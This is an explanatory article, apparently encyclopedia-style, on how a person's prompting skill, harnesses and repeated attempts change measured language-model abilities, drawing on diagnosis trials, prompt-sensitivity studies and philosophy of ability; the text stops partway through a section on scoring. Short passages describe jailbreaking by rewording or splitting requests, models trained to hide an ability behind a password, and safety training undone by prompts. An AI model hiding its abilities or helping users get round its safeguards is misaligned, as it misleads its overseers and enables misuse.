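# Novice and expert prompters: how much an AI model's abilities depend on who is asking

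## What elicitation skill is

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that has learned patterns from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to text. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, whether through the wording of the request (the prompt), tools, repeated attempts or further training. Elicitation skill is a person's ability to get useful work out of a model by choosing what to ask, operating the model, and judging and following up on its answers.

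People usually describe what a model can do without mentioning who prompted it. For example, a developer announces that its model can do research mathematics, or a medical journal reports that a chatbot did not help doctors. Someone else might have gotten a different result from the same model, so to interpret either claim, readers need to know how skilled the prompter was.

### Why a model has no single level of performance

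Unlike a pocket calculator, a language model may give the same person two different answers to the same question, because most products select its words partly at random. Its output also depends on what surrounds the question, including details that look trivial.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how the answer format affects a model's score. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, and collected 50 answers per question from each of two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The same models took two versions of the test. In one, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it received only the question and options and could answer freely, and a second program picked out its choice. Both sets of scores were then compared with the accuracy of real people who chatted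 with the same models about the same questions. The letter-only scores differed from the people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores by 10.

Tools and memory can move a score much further. The software that supplies them and calls the model repeatedly is known as a harness (or scaffold). ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026 the foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort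 set to "none". Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described much the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tester who did not know about the two settings would have reported only a third of the score.

The number of attempts matters for a simpler reason. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one try out of five. Ten independent tries then contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone who stops after one try will probably conclude that the model can't do it, and someone who runs ten will probably conclude that it can. (The ten tries only help a person who can tell the good answers from the bad ones, which is a skill of its own.)

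Elicitation skill also includes following up on a reply. A chat model's next answer depends on the whole conversation so far, so a user who writes "this is longer than I expected, is there a simpler way?" gets an answer that a user who accepts the first reply never sees.

These effects can compound. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine features of a test set-up each preserve 90% of what the model could have done, and the losses multiply, 39% remains. They offer this as an illustration, not an estimate, because real features interact and can make up for one another.

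### Three parts of the skill

It helps to split elicitation skill into knowing what to ask, operating the model, and judging the answer.

Knowing what to ask depends mostly on knowing the subject. A driver who asks why the engine stalls at idle on cold mornings gets a more useful answer than one who asks why the car is broken.

Operating the model means giving it the right material, switching on the right tools, and trying again when an attempt fails. Someone disputing a phone bill, for example, would upload the bill and the contract instead of describing them from memory, and would start a new chat if the old one went wrong.

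Judging the answer means spotting errors and prompting the model again until they are gone. For example, a cook who sees "one cup of salt" in a recipe for a single loaf asks the model to check the amount.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks that knowing the subject matters more than anything else. His *LLMs reward expertise* goes through a conversation that the mathematician Terence Tao had with ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. Tao's messages are short. He answers the gist of a reply instead of every point in it, says when something looks more complicated than he had hoped, and almost never follows the model's suggestions about where to go next. Goedecke says he could not have reached the same result even with unlimited use of the model, because the technique depends on understanding the mathematics. His description is persuasive,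 but it is one reader's account of one conversation, and nobody gave the same problem to a weaker mathematician for comparison. The conversation also shows that the parts of elicitation skill overlap in practice, since Tao uses the same knowledge to ask a good question and to see when an answer "looks weird".

Operating a model and judging its output are more easily separated. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) checked 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in January 2026 for eleven kinds of user behaviour. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier replies to refine their work, but the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the figure may not hold for people who ask once and leave. In the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced a document, a piece of code or a similar product, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely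 to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. A finished-looking product may discourage doubt. Anthropic also raises the possibility that users tested the code somewhere the company could not see.

### Experts who operate badly, and the reverse

The words "expert" and "novice" cause confusion in this field because they can refer to knowledge of the subject or to skill with models, and many people have only one of these. A domain expert knows the subject of the task, while an elicitation expert is skilled at operating models, whether or not they know the subject.

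The best-known case is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested 50 American physicians on difficult cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 on its own, with a prompt the researchers had refined over several rounds, scored 92%. Of the 25 physicians given GPT-4, 16 had never used it before, had used it once, or used it less than once a month.

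The trial did not test whether the doctors lost those 16 points through bad prompting, though the researchers suggest that training in prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists other explanations. Doctors may have clung to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Better prompts would not fix these failures of judgment. The trial's comparison of frequent and infrequent users is too imprecise to settle the matter (a gain of 5 points for the frequent users, with a margin from −7 to 16). A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, changed the model instead of the doctors, giving GPT-4 standing instructions to support a joint diagnosis.

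The reverse case is Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Price often gave GPT-5.4 Pro open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In April 2026 he posted a proof that he had obtained with a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history. A friend, an undergraduate in mathematics, realised that the proof was special, and specialists then had to extract the idea from raw output that one of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, called "quite poor". Elicitation skill can thus be spread over a group, since Erdős supplied the question, Price operated the model, and other people did most of the judging. We can't infer from this case how often the approach works, because other amateurs' failed attempts do not make the news.

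Some statistical evidence supports treating the abilities as separate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a 2025 preprint by Riedl and Weidmann, reports on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a model. It found that skill at solving problems alone and skill at solving them with AI were distinguishable traits. People who were better at working out what someone else knows and doesn't know did better with the model, but no better on their own.

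### The quantities, and how they can disagree

The model-alone score is how well a model does when it receives the task without a user in between. "Alone" is a slight exaggeration, because in the diagnosis trial clinicians had selected and tidied the cases and researchers had written the prompt. The user-with-model score is how well a person does on the task with the model's help. Uplift compares that score with what the same kind of person achieves without the model. Studies differ in what they mean by "without". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group could still search the internet.

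An invented example shows why all of these are necessary. Three people answer 100 questions about tax law, first on their own and then with each of two models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Who answers | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, plain prompt | – | 80 | 70 |
| Office clerk, new to tax law and to models | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Tax accountant who seldom uses models | 60 | 65 | 70 |
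| Programmer who uses models daily, new to tax law | 20 | 90 | 75 |

Model A has the higher model-alone score. The programmer would choose A, but the clerk would do better with B, which gives the clerk an uplift of 30 points, compared with 15 from A. The accountant scores 65 with A and 60 without a model, so a high user-with-model score can come with almost no uplift.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the result a given person or test gets from a model and the best result anyone has gotten from it. For model A, the best result is the programmer's 90, so the gap is 55 points for the clerk and 10 for the plain test of the model alone. The best result so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may do better later.

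Which model is better for a given group overall depends on the group's skill distribution, meaning how elicitation skill is spread among its members. In an office with 70 clerks, 25 accountants and 5 programmers like these, the average score is about 45 with model A and 56 with model B. With 10 clerks, 10 accountants and 80 programmers, the average is 82 with model A and 72 with model B.

Reachability is how likely the people who try are to find a prompt or method that brings out an ability. Suppose a model can answer some of the questions only when prompted with a trick that a randomly chosen person has a 5% chance of finding. If 20 people try independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An ability can therefore be out of reach for nearly everyone and still be likely to be found by someone, and once that person posts the trick online, others can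 use it without having to discover it themselves.

Real scores diverge in this way, though less neatly. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone in free text. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if the person had first tried the question unaided. Users left out information that the full question would have given the model, but they also caught some of its mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch. On individual questions, a model's score alone only weakly predicted how well people did with it (a correlation of about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match). The biology study by Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often outscored the novices who used them.

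Practice probably closes some of the gap. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses, although people who do well with a product are also more likely to keep using it.

### Ability and willingness

A model may fall short of its best work, but it may also decline to help. Developers add safeguards, which are training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A skilled user may find a way past these too, which is called jailbreaking.

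Improving a model's performance and getting past its refusals take different skills. Better documents, better tools and more attempts help when the model does a task badly. People get past refusals by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or switching to another model. Someone who is very good at getting past refusals but knows no chemistry may obtain a full set of instructions and not notice that one of the steps is wrong.

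A test score may not show whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times each without a user and scored every refusal as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what a person would get from the model as it stands, but misleading for measuring what the model could do with its safeguards removed, or for a user who knows how to get around them.

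The same study will often be cited for its finding on safeguards, so the exact wording matters. The summary says that 89.6% of the participants with models reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information. The detailed results say that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, a weaker claim because a participant who never mentioned the subject would count. The researchers also remark that a plausible but wrong answer may hold back a malicious user better than an open refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If so, the ability to judge answers matters even for misuse, since a novice in the subject could not tell a deliberately useless answer from an honest mistake, or either of them from a good answer.

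### Whose skill a claim assumes

Researchers seldom specify which users their published claims apply to. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models and found 18,574. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about the models tested. Among the full articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before they answer), only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They write that a claim about ability that omits such details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

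Omissions of this kind can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate a model. A claim that "AI fails at diagnosis" may rest on one plain prompt to a cheap model, which is roughly how the clerk would use it. A score of 99.9% on a set of puzzle games may rest on a harness with features that the model's developer designed, and few users work that way. Someone deciding whether to give a chatbot to a hospital's staff, or whether to worry about what a poisoner could learn from it, needs to know how closely those people resemble either of these testers.

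## What it means to say a model can do something if asked well

When a model does badly, its defenders often say that it could have done the task if someone had asked it well. Philosophers have long argued about such claims, mostly as applied to people. A pianist sitting with her hands in her lap can still play the piano, and the obvious explanation is that she would play if she tried. The conditional analysis of ability turns this explanation into a definition: S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried.

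David Hume proposed something like this in 1748, and G. E. Moore developed it in 1912. Both wanted to show that people can be able to act otherwise even if earlier events determine everything they do. The definition is roughly right in most everyday cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even its critics have to explain why it works as well as it does.

### When the attempt is out of reach

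Roderick Chisholm objected in 1964 that the conditional might be true of someone who can't make the attempt. Keith Lehrer gave the best-known example in "Cans without Ifs" (1968). Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing physical would stop him from taking one if he chose to, so the conditional is true. But the aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional only describes what would follow an attempt, so it doesn't account for an obstacle that prevents the attempt.

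The definition can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, but she can surely sink putts like that one. Defenders may reply that the definition covers only what she was in a position to do at that moment, not her general ability. That reply doesn't answer Lehrer's candy example.

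Several philosophers have tried to repair the definition. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable, but a person with the aversion can't form the desire. Christopher Peacocke required the attempt to be a "close" possibility, roughly one that we can't rely on not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an earlier version of the same entry, gives the counterexample of a person whose aversion is a passing mood. She could easily have been in another mood, so the attempt is a close possibility, but she can't take the candy while the mood lasts. Other philosophers define an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view has some of the same problems.

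Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) offered a more elaborate version, on which S can do X if S would do X by trying to do some action that is "practically available" to S. This allows that a nervous dancer can dance even if she flails whenever she tries to, because she dances well when she tries to do something else. However, they don't explain what makes an action available, which is what we need to know about the candy.

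### The prompt that nobody can find

For a model, the matching definition would be that it can do X if and only if it would do X if someone prompted it well. Now suppose a model usually gets tax questions wrong, but would get them right if a certain string of twenty words came before the question. The words make no sense together, so nobody would think of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, far too many to search blindly. The conditional is true, but nobody is in a position to make the attempt. (A developer could create a similar case on purpose, by training a model to hide an ability behind a password.)

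In Lehrer's case, the aversion belongs to the person whose ability is in question, but here the users lack the knowledge. So it seems natural to say that the model can answer tax questions and that people can't get it to. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish these two claims. They add that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model's help even if the model could not create it alone.

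Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning implicitly use a simple test, on which a model can do X if it does X reliably under some set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and any tools. On this test, a model that fails when prompted badly may still have the ability. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A clumsy prompt is a bit like a dark room, where we would blame Kevin's mistakes on the light and not on his ability.

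But a model can also succeed by accident. Suppose a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not done the addition. Harding and Sharadin therefore put a conditional back in. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" for short, without claiming that models have intentions.

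Testers check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The testers throw out the answers that fail this check and count the successes among the rest. If they have to throw out almost everything, the remaining successes are weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge two limits. The check can't distinguish between two processes that always produce the same answers, and for a task like translation, almost any change to the input should change the answer.

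This account excludes accidents but not the twenty-word string, because it requires only that suitable conditions exist, not that anyone could find them. Harding and Sharadin allow narrower claims about a model as people actually use it. To test these claims, testers hold fixed whatever users can't control and vary the rest, which in an ordinary chat product means the prompt. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, for example, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but would lack it in that product.

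Harding and Sharadin also describe a case where the obstacle lies in the model. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts something like hate speech, not how well it does it. As evidence, they note that a little further training can undo the effect and that some prompts get around it. But if training were so thorough that no prompt could ever make the model attempt hate speech, we would probably say that it had lost the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, as with Lehrer and the candy.

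One possible repair uses the idea of available actions. An action is available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as that action. This is more definite than any account of available actions that philosophers have offered for people. But the probability depends on the prompt, so we still have to decide which prompts to consider.

### From one conditional to a proportion of cases

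The missed putt suggests asking how often someone succeeds, instead of whether they would succeed in one imagined case. Some philosophers have taken this approach to dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass stuffed with styrofoam is as fragile as before, even though it wouldn't break if struck, so being fragile can't simply mean that something would break if struck. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman raise five further problems for definitions of this type. One is that a single conditional doesn't explain how one glass can be more fragile than another. Another is that a sturdy block with an Achilles' heel might break if hit at one unlikely angle, but that doesn't make it fragile.

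In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter describes a proposal that links each disposition to a "suitable proportion" of many precise conditionals. On this view, a fragile glass would break in enough of the cases, and a more fragile one would break in more of them. Vetter argues that the conditionals have to be maximally specific. For prompts, this would mean specifying the exact wording, the settings and everything earlier in the conversation, since any of these can change the result.

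Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, applies a similar idea to people. In a simplified form, S can do X if S does X in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do X. The golfer passes this test because she sinks most easy putts. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime (an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny) fails it. In Lehrer's candy example, the proportion is undefined if he never intends to take one in any relevant situation, so Jaster adds what she calls an existential requirement to handle such blocked intentions.

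The same idea is easy to write down for a language model. Let p be a prompt, or a longer method that includes follow-up messages. Let s(p) be the probability that the model does X when it receives p. Let w(p) be the weight given to p, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

ability at X = Σ w(p) · s(p)

The model's score is the sum of each prompt's success rate multiplied by its weight. For example, a plain question might work 20% of the time, a question with a worked example 60%, and a little-known trick 90%. The model then scores about 57% if the weights are equal, and about 34% if they are 70%, 25% and 5%.

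The model itself doesn't determine which weights are right. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how we count prompts. If we list the trick twice, in two versions that differ by a comma, the score rises from 57% to 65%, although the model hasn't changed. If we count every possible string of words equally, almost all the weight falls on gibberish. A test that uses only one prompt gives that prompt all the weight, usually with no stated reason.

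The skill distribution could supply the weights, with each prompt weighted by the chance that a randomly chosen member of a stated group would use it. This fits Harding and Sharadin's advice that a test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. A safety team might instead give more weight to the people who could do the most damage.

One objection is that a model's ability would then change whenever its users changed, even if the model stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry about theories on which the truth of "she can ride a bike" depends on what the speaker has in mind. It seems odd for a person's abilities to depend on someone else's interests. I think the objection is right about abilities that belong to the model alone, but a weighted score describes how a model performs for a group, so it should change when the group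 does.

### Three readings of "the model can do X"

Suppose a town is considering offering a chatbot to help residents appeal against parking fines. When most residents use it, they get appeals that leave out a crucial fact. A local lawyer who has paid tools and an afternoon to work on it gets a good appeal every time. Whether the chatbot "can write appeals" depends on which of three things we mean by "can".

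**Some prompt works.** On this reading, the chatbot can write appeals because a successful prompt exists, and that would be true even if the lawyer had failed to find it. This is the right reading for checking claims that a model can't do something, because one reliable prompt is enough to refute them. Harding and Sharadin note that for harms like hate speech, we may be concerned if the model produces them in any situation at all. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, since testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss the one that works.

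This reading greatly overstates what people will get from a model. It counts the twenty-word string that nobody will find and, unless we also require reliability, it counts flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random, and so has a tiny chance of writing any text. Mandelkern describes the conflict behind such cases, which is that we tend to think ability requires control, but also that doing something shows that you can do it.

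Another of Kenny's examples bears on repeated attempts. He can draw a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't draw a red one on request. Similarly, someone who can produce ten draft appeals, one of them good, but can't tell which one it is, can give the court a good appeal only by luck.

**Enough of a stated group's prompts work.** This reading sets a minimum for the weighted score, and by that standard the chatbot can't write appeals for the town's residents. It is the most useful reading for someone deciding whether to give a model to a particular group, such as a hospital's staff. Its main weakness is that an average hides rare successes. If 3% of 1,000 residents get a good appeal, the project has failed, but the same 30 successes would be a catastrophe if the task were making a poison. The answer also goes out of date when people learn to prompt better or somebody posts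 a trick online.

**The best-resourced member of the group succeeds.** On this reading the chatbot can write appeals, because the lawyer gets them. This suits security planning, where one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm. It also excludes prompts that no real person has found. But ordinary residents can learn very little from it about what they will get, and the lawyer might have written an equally good appeal without the chatbot. Resources don't guarantee success either. A single prompt from Liam Price, an amateur, led to a proof of an Erdős problem, and he would not have counted as the best-resourced member of a group that included professional mathematicians.

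These readings help explain a disagreement about comparing models. In HELM, a large testing project presented in 2022, Liang and colleagues used the same prompting strategies for every model and treated prompts as part of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should find the best conditions for each model, because the same prompt may hold one model back more than another. Their method is better for finding the most each model can do. Fixed prompts may be closer to what people get when they switch models without changing how they prompt, but only if the test prompts resemble their own.

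### Who gets the credit

If an expert's prompt contains part of the answer, some of the success belongs to the expert. In the extreme case, the user writes out a full solution and asks the model to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin exclude this case because the model is repeating text, not trying to solve the problem. Most cases are less clear, such as when a mathematician suggests a method or a doctor mentions the two diseases that seem most likely.

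One test measures how much information about the answer the prompt contains. Suppose a patient has one of 64 equally likely diseases. Finding the right one takes six yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. If the doctor's prompt narrows the list to four, only two questions are left, so the doctor has done two thirds of the narrowing. Real problems rarely come with a list of possibilities, but testers can use rougher checks. They can show the prompt to someone who doesn't know the subject and see whether that person can guess the answer. They can also write the prompt before they know the answer.

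This test doesn't sharply separate asking a question from helping to answer it. Deciding which symptoms to write down is part of making a diagnosis, and in the trial by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had done that part before GPT-4 received the cases. A patient describing the same illness in their own words might have left out a symptom needed for the diagnosis.

Another test is to use the same prompting method on new tasks. A general instruction such as "think step by step" can't contain the answer to a question the prompter has never seen. If it helps with many new questions, the ability probably comes mostly from the model. A hint that helps with only one problem is more likely to contain part of that problem's solution.

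New tasks can also show that an ability is narrower than it looked. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan discuss work by McCoy and colleagues on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. Someone who tested only a shift of 13 might have concluded that it could handle shift ciphers in general. Memorised answers can also mislead testers. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

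A model's failure on new tasks doesn't prove that the user did the work on the original one, because the model's ability may be narrow. For a one-off achievement like a new proof, there may be no similar task to test the model on. In such cases we have to look at what the user contributed. Price was an amateur, so he probably didn't supply the main idea of his proof. Terence Tao steered his conversation about the Jacobian Conjecture, so it is much harder to say how much of the result was his.

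It may be a mistake to divide the credit between the model and the prompt. Holtzman and Tan argue that a language model can be evaluated only as part of a system that includes a prompt and a method for choosing words, because the model doesn't give answers on its own. If a better prompt gets better results, they say, that is a capability of the system that uses the prompt. They compare this to measuring a program's speed, which can only be done on particular hardware.

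Their system includes the prompt but not the person who wrote it, and this matters because anyone can copy a prompt. Once Tao's first message is public, a beginner can paste it into the same model, but can't copy Tao's judgment about what to say when the model replies with something unexpected. For long conversations, then, it is more accurate to attribute the ability to the user and model together.

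I find this convincing as a description of what happened, but we can't use it to predict what will happen when the model has a different user. A hospital that buys the model doesn't get the expert who demonstrated it. Judging the user and model as a pair can also make the model look more useful than it is, since a user who already knows the answer and a model that repeats it would count as a successful pair. To find out what the model adds, we would have to compare how that user does with and without it, and then see how other users do with it.

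## How much the wording of a prompt changes results

Researchers can study wording without involving users by giving a model the same questions with many different prompts and comparing the scores. The difference between a typical prompt and the best one is roughly the most a person could gain by wording requests better, provided the researchers tried a wide enough range of prompts. That difference was often large in studies from 2022 to early 2024. Tests of later models have mostly found a much smaller difference, partly because the models improved and partly because some earlier scoring methods marked correct answers wrong.

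### Asking for the reasoning first

The best-known prompting technique gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared prompts that began with eight maths problems and their worked solutions with ordinary prompts that gave only the answers to the example problems. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) didn't benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Scores on the easiest problems barely rose or even fell.

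Wei and colleagues also tested why the technique worked. They asked the model for a row of dots before the answer, to test whether the extra length helped, and separately asked for the reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than an ordinary prompt. The style of the worked solutions mattered little. Three of the researchers wrote their own versions, and every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin. A user therefore had to know the technique, but didn't have to be good at writing the examples.

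Other researchers soon reduced the technique to the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers then built it into the training of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, as Holtzman and Tan recount.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method from Microsoft, on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt containing five examples and 90.2% with Medprompt.

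For each exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a set of practice questions and adds them to the prompt. It includes worked solutions that GPT-4 wrote earlier, except those that the researchers discarded for reaching the wrong answer. It then runs the prompt five times, with the exam question's options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

The researchers estimate that the worked reasoning added 3.4 percentage points and that the examples and the repeated voting added 2.2 each, although these numbers depend on the order in which they added the parts. Roughly a quarter of the gain therefore came from asking the model several times rather than from the prompt's wording.

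Medical knowledge didn't help in writing the prompts. In a simpler test without voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own worked solutions and 83.8% with solutions that clinical experts had written. The method also raised scores by an average of 7.3 points in other fields, including law, accounting and nursing. But it needs a large stock of practice questions with known answers, which few ordinary users have.

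A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five examples lowered its score, and a more detailed task description helped only slightly, though voting across repeated answers still helped. GPT-4 with Medprompt outscored o1-preview on only one of the nine medical tests in the main comparison, so on most of them, someone who just pasted the questions into o1-preview would have beaten an expert prompter using GPT-4.

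### Changes that shouldn't matter

Chain-of-thought prompts and Medprompt both give a model something useful to work with. Other experiments changed details that would make no difference to a human reader.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. They tried ten randomly chosen formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across several versions of the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

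Larger models and models with extra training in following instructions were also sensitive to formatting. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so people couldn't learn one good style and use it with every model.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions, most of them written by GPT-3.5. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's score by an average of 28 points and raised the score of a larger model from the same family by 46. When they asked GPT-3.5 which of two words was longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%.

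The best prompt could be far better than the average one. On a rhyming task, a model called Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 74% with its best prompt and 17% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product should look at the best score, while a developer presenting a new model should report the average. For a chatbot, whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

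combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

Falcon's combined score on the rhyming task is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. A model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would have a combined score of 0.57, so it would be the better choice for a chatbot even though its best score is lower.

These best scores are probably a little too high, because Mizrahi and colleagues tried each prompt on only 100 questions. In a sample of that size, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points, so the highest score among 200 prompts is probably partly due to luck. The researchers advise developers to test the winning prompt again on new questions.

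It would also be hard for anyone to become skilled at exploiting effects like these, since nobody could have guessed that "lacks" would help one model and harm a related one. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can write new versions of a prompt but can't predict which will work best either. A developer with hundreds of marked questions can find out by trial and error, but a person with one question and no answer key can't.

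### Estimating the scores of a hundred prompts

Testing 100 prompts in full costs 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a cheaper method called PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from a small sample of runs. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. Each cell will hold a 1 if the model answers correctly with that prompt and a 0 if it doesn't. The average of a row is that prompt's score.
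2. Run only a small share of the cells, chosen so that every prompt gets about the same number of runs, and so does every question.
3. Give each prompt a number θ for how well it works and each question a number β for how hard it is. The chance of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). Choose the values of θ and β that best fit the results so far.
4. Use this formula to fill in the empty cells with predicted chances.
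5. Average each row, and sort the averages from lowest to highest.

For example, suppose a prompt with θ = 1 has been run on two of four questions, with one right answer and one wrong. The other two questions have β = 0 and β = 2, so the formula predicts a 73% chance of success on the first and 27% on the second. The prompt's estimated score is (1 + 0 + 0.73 + 0.27) / 4, or 50%.

The method saves runs because each result gives information about both a prompt and a question. If the model fails with one prompt on questions it gets right with most others, that prompt's θ falls. The formula assumes that a good prompt helps with every question, so it will miss a prompt that improves answers to hard questions but worsens answers to easy ones. More advanced versions also use the text of the prompts, so results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones.

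In tests on three benchmarks, 200 runs (around 1% of the grid) were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the highest and lowest scores took more. On MMLU, the exam-style test that Chang and colleagues also used, PromptEval could estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with as many runs as it normally takes to test two.

The whole spread is useful because it contains percentiles. Only the worst 5% of prompts score at or below the 5th percentile, and only the best 5% score above the 95th. Suppose two models each take a test with the same 20 prompts. Model C scores 66% with two prompts, 70% with sixteen and 74% with two. Model D scores 40% with two prompts, 60% with four, 75% with eight and 80% with six.

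| | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70 | 66 | 70 | 74 |
| Model D | 70 | 40 | 75 | 80 |

C and D have equal means, but a test with one randomly chosen prompt would put D ahead 70% of the time. A company that can find a good prompt and build it into a product should choose D. A helpline whose users type their own questions might prefer C, because D does very badly with some prompts.

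Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 prompts each. Within a single subject, the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points. The differences were much smaller when averaged over all the subjects, because a prompt that did well in one subject often did badly in another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average with every prompt.

### When the scoring is at fault

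Two prompts can get different scores even when the answers they produce are equally good. Suppose a marking program accepts only the letter B, but the model replies with the full text of option B. The program would mark this wrong, though a person would mark it right. A prompt that happens to produce single letters will therefore score higher.

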